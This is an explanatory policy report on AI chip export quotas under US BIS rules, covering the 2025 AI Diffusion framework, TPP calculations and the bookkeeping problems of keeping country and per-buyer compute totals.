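# Counting the AI Computing Power Exported Under National and Company Quotas

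## What is a compute quota, and which export rules have used one?

A compute quota is a limit, written into export rules, on the amount of AI computing power that a country or a single buyer may receive. The most ambitious example came in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, gave most of the world's countries a fixed allowance of AI chips to last through 2027. BIS never enforced it. Two later US rules, from January and November 2026, limit quantities in other ways. The January rule uses a share of US sales, and the November rule uses a threshold for remote use. Any limit on quantity creates a bookkeeping problem for the regulator that ordinary export controls do not, because someone has to keep an accurate running total.

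### Licenses, exceptions and consignees

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government the power to require one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of Congress, explains that Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and may require a license for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country.

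Suppose a server leaves California for a distributor in Dubai. The distributor sells it to a company in Kenya, which later sells it to another Kenyan company. The shipment from California is an export, the sale from Dubai to Kenya is a reexport, and the last sale is an in-country transfer. US rules can cover all three, though only the export passes through a US port. They can also cover chips that never enter the United States, because the "foreign direct product" rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips.

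A license exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license if the exporter meets stated conditions. A consignee is a party that receives a shipment. An intermediate consignee, such as a freight agent, passes the goods along, and the ultimate consignee is the final recipient. The ultimate consignee of AI chips can be unclear because one company may own the chips, another may run the data center that houses them, and a third may rent the computing power. In the parts of the January 2025 rule that depend on who the ultimate consignee is, BIS treated the chips' owner as that consignee.

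### Why BIS controls chips, and what a quota adds

BIS gave its reasons in the rule that created the country allowances, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Advanced AI models could help their users design weapons, run cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. Training such a model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, and the amount of computation used is a fair proxy for the model's capability, so a government that limits the chips limits who can train these models. Chips are also easier to hold back than trained models. A thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and send them anywhere at once, while a cluster consists of thousands of physical objects that somebody has to ship.

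Since October 2022, BIS had required licenses to send even small numbers of these chips to China. It wrote the 2025 rule because it was worried about large numbers going everywhere else. BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not buy at home.

Regulators usually deal with a worrying export by refusing it or by judging each application on its merits. BIS long reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. The same rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of its US volume. Under a ban or a pure case-by-case policy, the official reviewing an application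 needs to know about the buyer, the item and the use. The amount other buyers have already received may be relevant, but it does not decide the outcome.

For a country with a quota, BIS planned to presume approval of license applications until the chips already licensed there filled the allowance, and to deny applications after that. Two equally trustworthy buyers could therefore submit identical applications a week apart and get opposite answers. These decisions depend on an accurate running total. If BIS counts too many chips, it turns away legitimate customers, and if it counts too few, it approves exports beyond the allowance.

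### Measuring chips in TPP

A count of chips would make a poor quota, because chips differ so much in power. BIS counts total processing performance (TPP) instead, and refers exporters to the technical notes on its control list for the calculation. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and it makes up most of the work in training and running an AI model. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' datasheets conventionally count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

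Take the H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the more powerful version. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips over zeros in the data, and a note at the foot of the table says that the speed without it is half as much. The TPP formula uses the speed without sparsity:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures lead to the same place. The datasheet speed is half as high and the numbers are twice as long.

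The January 2025 rule allowed one country 790 million TPP, which is roughly 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Its small-quantity exception limited one buyer to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Nvidia sells the chip in servers of eight, so the buyer's limit was a little over 210 servers.

Errors in this conversion can make a total wrong even when no one cheats. An exporter who copies the datasheet's headline number, which includes sparsity, reports double the true TPP. The same datasheet also lists a slower H100, on a card that plugs into a standard server slot, which comes to about 12,100 TPP. A shipping record that lists "10,000 H100s" could therefore mean 158 million TPP or 121 million, a difference larger than the yearly limit for one small buyer.

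The January 2025 limits covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of area was high enough. An H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. Chips outside these limits did not count toward a country's allowance, however many it bought.

### The January 2025 rule

The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and divided countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 allies could generally receive chips in those places under a license exception, once they had certified how they would use them. The allies were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The existing near-ban stayed in place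 for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China; export lawyers call the embargoed countries "Country Group D:5". Every other country got an allocation, and buyers there had three ways to get chips. They could apply for an ordinary license, which counted against the country's 790 million TPP. They could buy small quantities under a license exception, up to a yearly limit per buyer. Or a data center owner could apply to become a validated end user, a company that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without individual licenses, in return for security measures and reporting.

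The country figure was lower than it may seem, because it had to last three years and BIS set the same default for every country, so India had the same allocation as Malta. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have it raised, at most to double. The figure did not limit all the computing power in a country, because it did not cover validated end users. A company with "national" validated status had its own allocation in each country where it held that status, starting at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rising to 5.064 billion in 2027. The later figure is about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the default allocation shared by all of a country's licensed buyers, and several such companies could operate in the same country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company that gains validated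 status partway through the period, after which its chips no longer count against the country's figure. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could seek "universal" status, which allowed them to place up to 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and up to 25 percent in all such countries together.

BIS deliberately set the gap between the channels. It wanted the largest clusters to be in places with a low risk of chips being diverted to unauthorized users or locations. It also wanted other countries to have enough computing power to build any model short of the frontier, and it expected the modest country quota to push serious buyers to seek validated status and accept its security conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) quotes the agency's phrase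 for the result, a "trusted technology ecosystem".

The main objection to quotas is that they turn away customers who have done nothing wrong. Once a country's allocation is full, the next buyer is refused because of what others there bought, and the United States loses a sale to a country it may consider a friend. Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO, were among the countries with allocations. Industry and US allies protested, and the Trump administration took the opposite approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) quotes the plan's goal of exporting American AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". BIS had partly addressed the objection by exempting good customers from the quota if they became validated end users. How well this worked would have depended on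 how many companies BIS could vet and how fast, but it was never tested.

### From publication to rescission

BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It formally took effect on January 13, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, and until January 2026 for some security requirements. On May 12 and 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

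The announcement did not repeal the rule. GAO found that Commerce had published two versions, saying in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce later explained that it had only begun the process. Until it finished, the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of rules in force. In May 2026, answering a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the law required Commerce to submit to Congress.

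Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. The 2025 rule moved that requirement into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide one. Holland & Knight (2026) recount that when BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that it had not, because the non-enforcement policy covered only destination-based controls, and only for deals that did not involve companies covered by the older requirement.

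BIS formally rescinded the 2025 rule on November 19, 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It replaced the worldwide license requirement and the country allocations with a license requirement for five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). US-based companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS also added a control on data centers that rent computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, which applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the 2025 rule's license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

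No country quota for AI chips was ever enforced. No exporter had to apply for a license under an allocation, and no country could use one up. The public dashboard BIS planned for showing each country's licensed total is dated January 15, 2025, the day of publication. As a result, there is no record of a real count to compare with the chips actually in a country. The text of the rule is good evidence of what BIS planned to count and from which documents, but not that the plan would have worked. Evidence on that has to come from later quantity limits, enforcement cases, and quotas that governments have run for years on other goods, though none is a perfect match. Enforcement cases, for instance, cover only the shipments that investigators found, so they can show how a total goes wrong but not how often.

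## How was the running total for each country to be kept?

BIS planned to keep each country's total by adding up the TPP in the licenses it granted. Its staff would not have needed to know how many chips had arrived or were still working. This method would have been simple to run, but BIS also described the allocation as a limit on the computing power installed in a country, and a list of licenses doesn't show how much is installed.

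Three quantities are easy to confuse. The licensed total is the TPP that BIS has approved for export to a country, whether or not anyone has shipped it. The shipped total is the TPP that exporters have sent. The installed base is the TPP present in the country at a given moment, excluding chips that have failed or gone elsewhere.

### From purchase order to dashboard

Suppose a company in Poland without validated status wants 5,000 H100s, too many for the small-quantity exception. Its supplier applies for a license through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, and attaches a purchase order or an equally firm contract for the actual number of chips. The supplier adds up the TPP of all the chips and enters the total, about 79 million, in block 22(j) of the form, the box for a technical description of the item. BIS also encouraged applicants to explain the calculation in an accompanying letter.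 If the customer wants chips for Portugal too, the supplier must file a separate application with its own TPP figure, so that BIS knows how much to count toward each country's total.

BIS then checks Poland's total and, if it is below 790 million, presumes that it will approve the application. If it does approve, it adds the 79 million, a tenth of the allocation, to the total and generally limits the license to the quantity on the purchase order. Once the allocation is full, BIS applies a policy of denial. Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), interprets this as a flat refusal, which is stricter than the presumption of denial for China, which an applicant can try to overcome.

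The regulation has no instruction for an application that would take a country's total over its allocation. If BIS has licensed 760 million TPP and receives an application for 79 million, the allocation is not full, so the policy of denial does not apply. But the presumption of approval covers only another 30 million. BIS might have approved part of the order or refused all of it. BIS also did not explain whether competing applications would rank by date of filing or date of decision, which could determine who got the last chips.

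The ledger also depends on applicants' arithmetic, which even a careful reader can get wrong. *Computational Resource Control*, a February 2025 brief from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, used the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity and arrived at 31,664 TPP per chip. At that figure, the country allocation would be worth about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, but the formula excludes sparsity. An exporter who made the same mistake in block 22(j) would use up a country's allocation twice as fast. BIS could catch the error by redoing the calculation if the purchase order named the chip model.

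BIS planned a public dashboard that would list each country's allocation next to the "TPP licensed to date", updated from the purchase orders in license applications. The public would see only the total, not individual buyers' orders. Suppliers could check the dashboard before spending weeks negotiating a sale that BIS was certain to refuse. Buyers could also see when the allocation was running out, which would give them a reason to apply early and request large amounts.

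If a government's security assurances earned it a higher limit, BIS would add the country to a list in the regulations and raise its allocation to at most 1.58 billion TPP. The list was empty when BIS published the rule. A license applicant who wanted more than the allocation permitted could start the process without waiting for diplomats, by saying so in the application and naming foreign officials for BIS to contact. An increase would not have changed how BIS counted computing power toward the limit.

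### Why BIS wanted purchase orders and short licenses

If no purchase order were required, a trader could apply for most of a country's allocation on the first day and only then look for buyers who had no other way to get chips. The purchase order ties each application to an actual sale. BIS would normally license only the quantity on the order, so the applicant could not add extra for later.

The one-year license addresses a different kind of hoarding, in which a buyer holds an approval without using it. BIS licenses generally last four years, so a buyer could have held one unused for the entire three-year allocation period. For advanced chips, BIS cut the normal term to one year, the same as for goods in "short supply", whose export the United States restricts because they are scarce at home. An exporter who needed longer could ask for it in the application or request an extension.

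These measures are sensible, but a purchase order may be contingent on the license, and if the contract lets the buyer cancel cheaply, the order commits it to little. The buyer can get a license for 200 million TPP, wait to see whether its data center gets funding, and let the license expire if it does not. For that year, a quarter of the country's allocation is unavailable to anyone else.

It is unclear whether BIS would subtract the unused 200 million TPP from the total, because neither the regulation nor its preamble (the explanation that precedes the legal text) includes this obvious step. Under the regulation, BIS adds up the TPP it has licensed since the start of 2025. Read literally, that includes TPP from expired licenses. On that reading, the 200 million would stay in the total through 2027 even though no chips were shipped. The one-year limit would stop the buyer from using an old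 approval without making any of the quota available to other buyers again.

BIS might well have subtracted expired licenses routinely. Nothing in the regulation forbids it, and the drafters may have thought it too obvious to mention. But a Polish company deciding whether to rent a building for its servers could not have relied on BIS doing so.

A late delivery can cause the same chips to be counted twice. Suppose a manufacturer falls behind and a shipment is ready in the thirteenth month. If the exporter has obtained an extension, the original license covers the shipment and the total stays the same. If the exporter has let the license lapse and applies again, BIS licenses the same chips a second time. Unless BIS removes the first entry, the ledger shows double the real quantity.

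### A limit on chips installed, or on licenses granted?

Under the country paragraph of the regulation, the running total includes licenses from 2025 onward and excludes chips exported before then. BIS calls the 790 million TPP allocation a "permitted cumulative installed base", though that term would literally mean the computing power in the country's data centers. A country that imported 100,000 H100s in 2024 would start at zero, even though its installed base would already be about 1.58 billion TPP, twice the allocation.

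BIS most likely used "installed base" to mean that the 790 million does not renew each year. The same sentence contrasts the phrase with new TPP on top of what a country had in previous years, and IDSA also read the figure as a one-time allowance. On this reading, the phrase determines how long the figure has to last, and the counting sentence determines what BIS adds up. That makes the paragraph workable, but it gives "installed base" a meaning that few readers would guess.

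The 790 million TPP limit covers the three years through the end of 2027 as a whole. The regulation has BIS totaling licenses "cumulatively beginning in 2025", and one passage of the preamble also applies the figure to the entire period. Elsewhere in the preamble, however, BIS wrote that it would total the TPP licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year". If the total restarted every year, a country could receive 790 million TPP three times, or 2.37 billion by the end of 2027. The regulation takes precedence because it binds exporters, while the preamble only explains it. The calendar-year phrase may have come from the small-quantity exception, which does have a yearly limit.

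BIS also gave different dates for the start of the count. The preamble used the rule's effective date, January 13, 2025, while the dashboard used January 1. The compliance date, May 15, would matter more than this twelve-day difference. Until then, an exporter generally needed no license to send advanced chips to a country like Poland, because the older license requirements applied to other groups of countries. Chips that reached Poland in March 2025 were not exported "before 2025", so the regulation does not exclude them. But they arrived without a license, so BIS had nothing to add to the total. Polish buyers who read the rule in January therefore had four months to stock up without using any of their country's allocation.

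BIS set no figure for the years after 2027 and planned to decide in annual reviews with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It did not explain whether the count under a new allocation would start from zero or include the chips already in the country. A buyer with a license issued in December 2027 could presumably still import chips under it during 2028, and BIS would need to decide which period's allocation those chips counted against.

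### Chips that fail, move or change hands

In the preamble, BIS promised that chips would stop counting toward a country's allocation once they failed or were lost, damaged, relocated or resold. This is the only part of the country system that would have brought the running total closer to what was actually installed there.

BIS had promised a credit for country totals but created no way to claim it. In the regulation, the promise appears in the paragraph on national validated end users, the companies with allocations of their own, but not in the paragraph on countries. The difference makes practical sense because a validated end user had to send BIS an inventory of its chips twice a year, including an account of those it had lost, sold or moved. The rule did not require this of ordinary license holders, though BIS could have made it a condition of individual licenses.

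The list of reasons also suits a company better than a country. When a data center owner in Warsaw sells a thousand chips to a company in Kraków, the owner's holdings fall, but the number of chips in Poland stays the same. If BIS subtracted those chips from Poland's total, Poland could import another thousand under its quota. Only a sale or move abroad should reduce a country's total. In the preamble, BIS used the same five reasons for companies and countries, probably without considering what "resale" would mean for a country.

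The total could also come out too high. The worldwide license requirement covered transfers within a country, so the sale from Warsaw to Kraków might itself need a license. If BIS added every license for Poland to Poland's total, it would count the same chips twice even though they never left the country. BIS wrote in the preamble that it would count exports and reexports, which suggests that domestic sales would not add to the total. But the counting sentence in the regulation refers only to items "licensed to each destination", which could be read either way.

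If the Warsaw company lawfully resells its chips to Kenya, BIS licenses the reexport and counts them against Kenya's allocation. Unless BIS also credits Poland's allocation, the same chips count against both countries, though they are only in Kenya. BIS would already have the reexport license on file, so it would not need to rely on the seller's word for the sale, but it would still have to find out whether the chips had shipped.

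Failures are harder to check. An owner who reports that a fire destroyed 1,000 H100s may be telling the truth, or may have sold them to a smuggler. If BIS accepts a false report without investigating, it allows 1,000 more to be imported. A total that never goes down avoids this problem, but it is somewhat unfair to honest owners, since after three years a country may have fewer working chips than its total suggests. The unfairness would probably be modest for ordinary breakdowns, because BIS already had a license exception for replacing defective parts one for one. Where a manufacturer could use it, the replacement would need no new license and add nothing to the total.

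On balance, leaving the automatic credit out of the regulation was safer. BIS could have allowed credits where it had evidence from someone other than the owner, such as a manufacturer's record of taking back a faulty board. But BIS promised a much broader credit in the preamble, and a government negotiating over its allocation might reasonably have expected to get it.

### Do an American company's chips use up Poland's allocation?

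Under the regulation, BIS presumes approval of license applications from companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies, without reference to any allocation. Perkins Coie reads the licensing policy the same way. The decision depends on the remaining quota only when the chips are going to a company from outside the allied group. If an American cloud company without validated status applies for a license to install chips in Poland, for example, Poland's allocation cannot block it.

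Whether the American company's chips count toward the 790 million is a separate question. The counting sentence covers everything that BIS licenses to a destination and contains no exception for allied companies. BIS also wrote in its answers to frequently asked questions that any TPP it licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country. If the American company's chips do count, it could receive 600 million TPP and leave 190 million for all Polish buyers combined. It could also keep buying after the Polish companies had reached the limit, which would raise Poland's licensed total well above 790 million.

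That would be strange, because BIS introduced the allocation as a limit on companies from outside the allied group, and a company would be using up a limit that does not apply to it. The example in the answers also omits the location of the company's headquarters, and BIS noted on the same page that the published rule would override anything on it that conflicted. The wording still favors counting the chips, but a Polish minister would have wanted a definite answer before inviting an American company to build.

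The ledger counted chips by location, which also helped some companies from quota countries. A Polish company that wanted to build in Germany would need a license, because it could not use the exception for allied companies. But BIS presumed approval for licenses to allied destinations, and Germany had no allocation to fill. The company could add computing power there without using any of Poland's 790 million.

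Once a company becomes a validated end user, its later purchases stop counting against the host country, but BIS did not explain what happens to the licenses already counted. Suppose a company has received 400 million TPP under ordinary licenses and then gains national validated end user status. The company's own allocation limits its installed base, so those chips would seem to count toward it. If BIS also leaves them in the country's total, it counts them twice, but if it removes them, the country gains room for 400 million TPP of new licenses.

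### The four totals in one country

A hypothetical country starts 2025 with no controlled chips. BIS grants one license for 300 million TPP and another for 400 million. Exporters ship 650 million before the licenses expire. Of the chips that arrive, 20 million TPP fail and are not replaced, and the owners lawfully resell 60 million abroad. Ten other buyers each receive the maximum 26.9 million TPP under the small-quantity exception. One national validated end user holds 633 million.

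| Total | Calculation, in millions of TPP | Result | Room left under 790 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Licensed total | 300 + 400 | 700 | 90 |
| Shipped total under those licenses | 700 − 50 | 650 | 140 |
| Installed base bound by the quota | 650 − 20 − 60 | 570 | 220 |
| All controlled compute present | 570 + 269 + 633 | 1,472 | not comparable |

Now a new buyer applies for 120 million TPP, about 7,600 H100s. If BIS counts licenses, the application would bring the total to 820 million, which exceeds the allocation. If BIS counts shipments, the total would be 770 million, and the buyer gets its chips. If BIS counts only the chips still installed, the total would be well below the allocation.

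The dashboard would have shown 700 million for "TPP licensed to date". That overstates the chips present under ordinary licenses by 130 million TPP, because it includes chips that never shipped, no longer work or have gone abroad. It is also less than half of the 1,472 million TPP in the country as a whole, so it would have been a very poor measure of national computing power.

BIS deliberately excluded most of the difference, but the small-quantity buyers had not accepted the security and reporting duties of a validated end user. Their chips and those under ordinary licenses total 839 million TPP, which exceeds the country's allocation, even though the licensed total is still below it. If the same ten buyers took the maximum in all three years, they alone would receive 807 million TPP. BIS judged each purchase too small to matter for training the most advanced models. That is reasonable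 for ten separate buyers, but less reassuring if the country figure is meant to limit how many chips a smuggler could find there.

In a real country, even the largest figure would leave out some chips, such as those from before 2025. It would also leave out chips in a factory or warehouse on their way to customers elsewhere, under the license exception for manufacturing. BIS did not count these toward any country's limit, although companies had to record how many entered and left each facility and update the records at least every six months. In a country that assembles servers for export, this stock could be large on any given day and have little to do with the computing power that local companies can use.

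### What if BIS had counted at the border?

Governments have limited imports of goods such as sugar and cheese for decades, often counting them at customs. In the United States, an importer generally claims part of a quota by filing an entry summary, the document for declaring goods and paying duty on them. Customs officials then subtract the quantity from what remains of the quota. If importers claim more than the whole quota when it opens, each receives a proportional share. Once the quota is full, importers may have to hold later shipments in a bonded warehouse or pay a higher duty on them, depending on the type of quota. The European Union runs many of its quotas in a similar way through a central database, and customs authorities must return to the quota any amount that an importer has drawn but not used.

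A customs ledger of this kind has the advantage of recording only goods that have arrived, so a failed sale does not use up quota. In the example, it would show 650 million TPP for the chips under ordinary licenses, leaving enough quota for the buyer who wanted 120 million.

A count of imports would not show the installed base, though import quotas usually don't require that. A quota on cheese protects domestic producers from the amount that arrives each year, so an importer cannot bring in more just because some has been eaten. AI chips remain useful for years, and BIS was worried about how many a country could accumulate. Its limit therefore applied to the stock of chips in a country, which neither licenses nor customs entries quite measure.

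A more basic obstacle was that BIS wanted to limit what other countries received but had no authority over their customs officers, whereas a government that sets an import quota controls the border where the goods come in. BIS could see exports from American ports, but a server may travel from Taiwan to Poland without passing through the United States. Customs codes would not help much, because they classify a server as a type of computer and do not record its TPP. To enforce the limit, BIS would have needed more than a hundred governments, many of which disliked the policy, to count chips in a unit that their customs systems did not use.

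By contrast, BIS issues licenses itself, and every lawful sale that counted toward an allocation needed one, including sales that never passed through an American port. BIS could refuse a sale before the chips shipped, which is much easier than turning back a cargo. It could also calculate the current total from its own decisions without waiting for reports from abroad. If a licensed sale fell through, the total would be too high, so the error would not allow extra chips to be exported.

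These are good reasons to count at licensing, but they do not justify keeping unused approvals on the ledger forever. Import quotas offer some remedies. The European Union requires importers of certain farm products to obtain licenses and put up a deposit, which they can lose if they don't use the license. A deposit would have made the contingent purchase order a more serious commitment. BIS could also have reserved the full amount when it granted a license and, when the license expired, released whatever had not shipped. In the example, the total would be 700 million while the licenses were valid and fall to 650 million afterward.

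To keep this total, BIS would need one more number for each license, the quantity that actually shipped, which the exporter knows. To lower the total from 650 million to 570 million, BIS would have to learn about every chip that failed or left the country, usually from owners who would gain quota by reporting more losses.

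## Who knows how much compute a single buyer has received?

When a company buys chips from several suppliers, often only the company knows the total. Each supplier knows what it has sold, and BIS knows what the suppliers and the buyer report. To track a country's allocation, BIS could at least add up the licenses it had granted. It couldn't do this for companies that received chips without individual licenses. Among these companies, the January 2025 rule set TPP limits for small buyers and for the pre-approved data center owners known as national validated end users. BIS asked small buyers for little more than a signature, while validated end users had to submit regular inventories.

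### The allowance for small buyers

The small-quantity exception was set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025). Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year under the exception from all exporters combined. Chips bought under an ordinary license did not count toward the limit.

The exporter had to get a signed certificate from the buyer before shipping. If a shipment totaled 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to email BIS before the shipment left. The exporter had to email BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days after any shipment. The buyer did not have to contact BIS until it had received the full 26.9 million TPP, and then it had to send an email.

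BIS counted all the compute a buyer received during the year, even if the buyer no longer had it. A server later destroyed in a fire still counted against the buyer's allowance, so the total was simpler to calculate than a count of installed chips.

Even an honest buyer can find it hard to work out its total. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips. If a Brazilian group has subsidiaries in Kenya and Poland, they all share one allowance, and someone at headquarters has to add up their purchases. But in the preamble BIS referred only to the entity that owns the chips, so the Kenyan subsidiary might have thought it had its own allowance. The buyer also has to convert its chips into TPP. If it counted the faster H100 chip at the slower card's figure of about 12,100, it could receive 35 million TPP and believe it had stayed within the limit.

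No exporter ever needed the exception, because BIS did not enforce the license requirement behind it. The small-buyer system is still worth studying, because any per-buyer limit that covers several sellers will face the same difficulty.

### What the buyer had to sign

In the certificate, the buyer acknowledged that the chips would come under the exception and agreed not to pass them to prohibited users. It also certified that it had not received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year. The buyer had to describe the items, but only in general terms, such as BIS's example "Boards classified under ECCN 4A090.a", which identifies an entry on the control list. The form had no space for the number of boards, their TPP or the amount the buyer had received so far.

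BIS described a stronger certificate in the preamble than the regulation itself requires. In the preamble's version, the buyer also had to certify that the new order would not put the buyer over the limit. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily summarized the duty that way in *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*, and an exporter who read only the preamble would have done the same.

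The omission matters most for a buyer close to its limit. Suppose a company has received 212 servers with eight H100s each, or 26.85 million TPP. It can truthfully certify that it has received less than 26.9 million TPP and order another 200 servers, even though that shipment would break the yearly limit, which is in a separate paragraph.

The email that the buyer must send BIS has a similar flaw. A company that buys only these servers never lands exactly on the limit of 26.9 million TPP, because 212 servers fall short of it and a 213th brings the total to 26.98 million. Read literally, the rule requires no email from a company that stops at 212, and requires one only after the company has exceeded the limit. The rule doesn't say so, but BIS presumably wanted an email from any buyer that had effectively used up its allowance.

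It is also unclear how long a certificate lasts. For sales to companies in allied countries, BIS stated that each buyer had to certify only once. It did not say this for small buyers, and the preamble mentions "the specific transaction", so the safer reading is that they need a new certificate for each sale. But BIS set no expiry date, so an exporter could apparently ship in October on a certificate that the buyer signed in January.

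The exporter's and the buyer's totals for a year can differ even if both are correct. The paragraph that sets the limit counts chips exported in a calendar year, while the definition of the buyer's cumulative TPP counts chips received in that year. If chips totaling 10 million TPP leave a warehouse on December 28 and arrive on January 6, they count toward the old year by export date and the new year by arrival date. A buyer that had already received 20 million TPP in the old year would be over that year's limit by export date but under it by arrival date.

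### Two orders at once

Suppose a Kenyan company that has bought no chips this year orders 20 million TPP, about 1,260 H100s, from each of two exporters. It might expect one of them to deliver late, or two of its departments might not have talked to each other. It signs a certificate for exporter A on May 4 and another for exporter B on May 6. Both certificates are true because the company has received nothing yet. A's servers leave on June 1 and arrive on June 8, and B's leave on June 3 and arrive on June 10. The company now has 40 million TPP, 13.1 million (about 830 H100s) over the limit.

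A duty to correct outdated certificates would not have prevented this. After A's delivery the company has received 20 million TPP, so it can still truthfully certify that it has not received 26.9 million. The certificate it gave B stays true until B's servers arrive and push the total over the limit.

Neither exporter could have noticed, because A and B are competitors and each saw only its own order, which was comfortably below the limit. The company would have found it harder to sign the preamble's stronger certificate for B, since it knew that 20 million TPP was on the way from A. But a company that compared the new order only with past deliveries might still have signed in good faith.

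To remove the doubt, the certificate would need to state the TPP the company has received this year, the TPP it has on order from other exporters, and the TPP in this order. Unless it lied, the company would have written 0, 20 million and 20 million on B's form, and B could have added them up and refused to ship.

### What BIS could have pieced together

BIS would have known more about the buyer's total than either exporter. Both shipments are larger than 3.2 million TPP, so A and B each have to email BIS before shipping. If both emails include the buyer's name and the amount, an official can add the two 20 million TPP shipments together and tell B not to ship.

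But BIS did not specify what the notice had to contain, set a minimum period between the notice and the shipment, or require the exporter to wait for a reply. B could have sent its notice an hour before shipping. The advance notices and the certificate copies also went to the same address with the same subject line, "LPP Shipment", so staff would have had to open each email to tell them apart.

A buyer could also keep each shipment below the threshold, since 25 H100 servers come to 3.17 million TPP. Eight shipments of that size and a ninth of 12 servers would deliver the 212 servers that fit in the yearly allowance without any advance notice. BIS would receive nine certificate copies that list no quantities, so they would look the same as copies for nine shipments of one server each.

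Export filings would have filled some of this gap. Exporters in the United States declare shipments through the Automated Export System, and a notice to them, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), introduced a code for sales under the exception. The system would reject a C75 filing with an ineligible country, item code or mode of transport, but the notice mentions no check on the buyer's total. BIS could still have added up the quantities in all the C75 filings for one buyer, which it could not do with the certificates. The filings cover exports from the United States, so they would not have included a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Kenya.

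The same rule had a stricter reporting requirement under License Exception Notified Advanced Computing, which covers certain chips for China and other embargoed countries. Exporters have to notify BIS through its online licensing system at least 25 days before shipping. The 2025 rule added to that notice a list of everything BIS had approved for the buyer in the past 12 months. A similar notice for small buyers would have given BIS time to add up their orders, though it would have delayed each sale by almost a month. BIS could have limited the wait to shipments above 3.2 million TPP.

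One official with a spreadsheet might have been able to handle the emails, since BIS estimated that the whole rule would add only 800 submissions to its existing paperwork. But that estimate looks low if most chip orders were to use the exception and each shipment needed at least one email.

### Who answers for a wrong total?

The exporter is responsible for a limit on the buyer's yearly total, but it cannot see that total. Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an online copy of the trade regulations, includes a general provision under which an exporter that uses any license exception certifies that the sale meets all of that exception's conditions. Here, the yearly limit is one of them. In the Kenyan example, B certifies this when it ships, even though the total depends on what A is doing.

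An exporter that makes a false statement in its export filing may also violate the ban on false statements to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds whoever transmits the filing responsible for its accuracy, unless that person can show that they reasonably relied on information from others. A certificate with no warning signs would be good evidence of that. But this protection covers only the filing. The small-buyer exception has no similar protection for an exporter whose shipment takes the buyer over the limit. BIS might well have chosen not to penalize B, but no written rule assured B of that.

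A penalty case on another subject gives some idea of what BIS expects exporters to check. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* describes a $500,000 civil penalty for 74 shipments to a company on the US list of restricted parties. The company was a contractor that the exporter's customer had chosen to assemble and test the goods, and the exporter's screening system failed to catch it. The exporter already knew where it was sending the goods, so it was penalized for failing to check its own information. B, by contrast, could search all its records and still find nothing about A.

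The threat of a penalty would therefore make exporters collect certificates carefully and watch for obvious problems, such as a buyer asking to split a large order into several small ones. It would not help them find out what a buyer has bought from their competitors. Exporters also have a commercial reason not to ask too many questions, since a buyer who dislikes being questioned can buy from another exporter.

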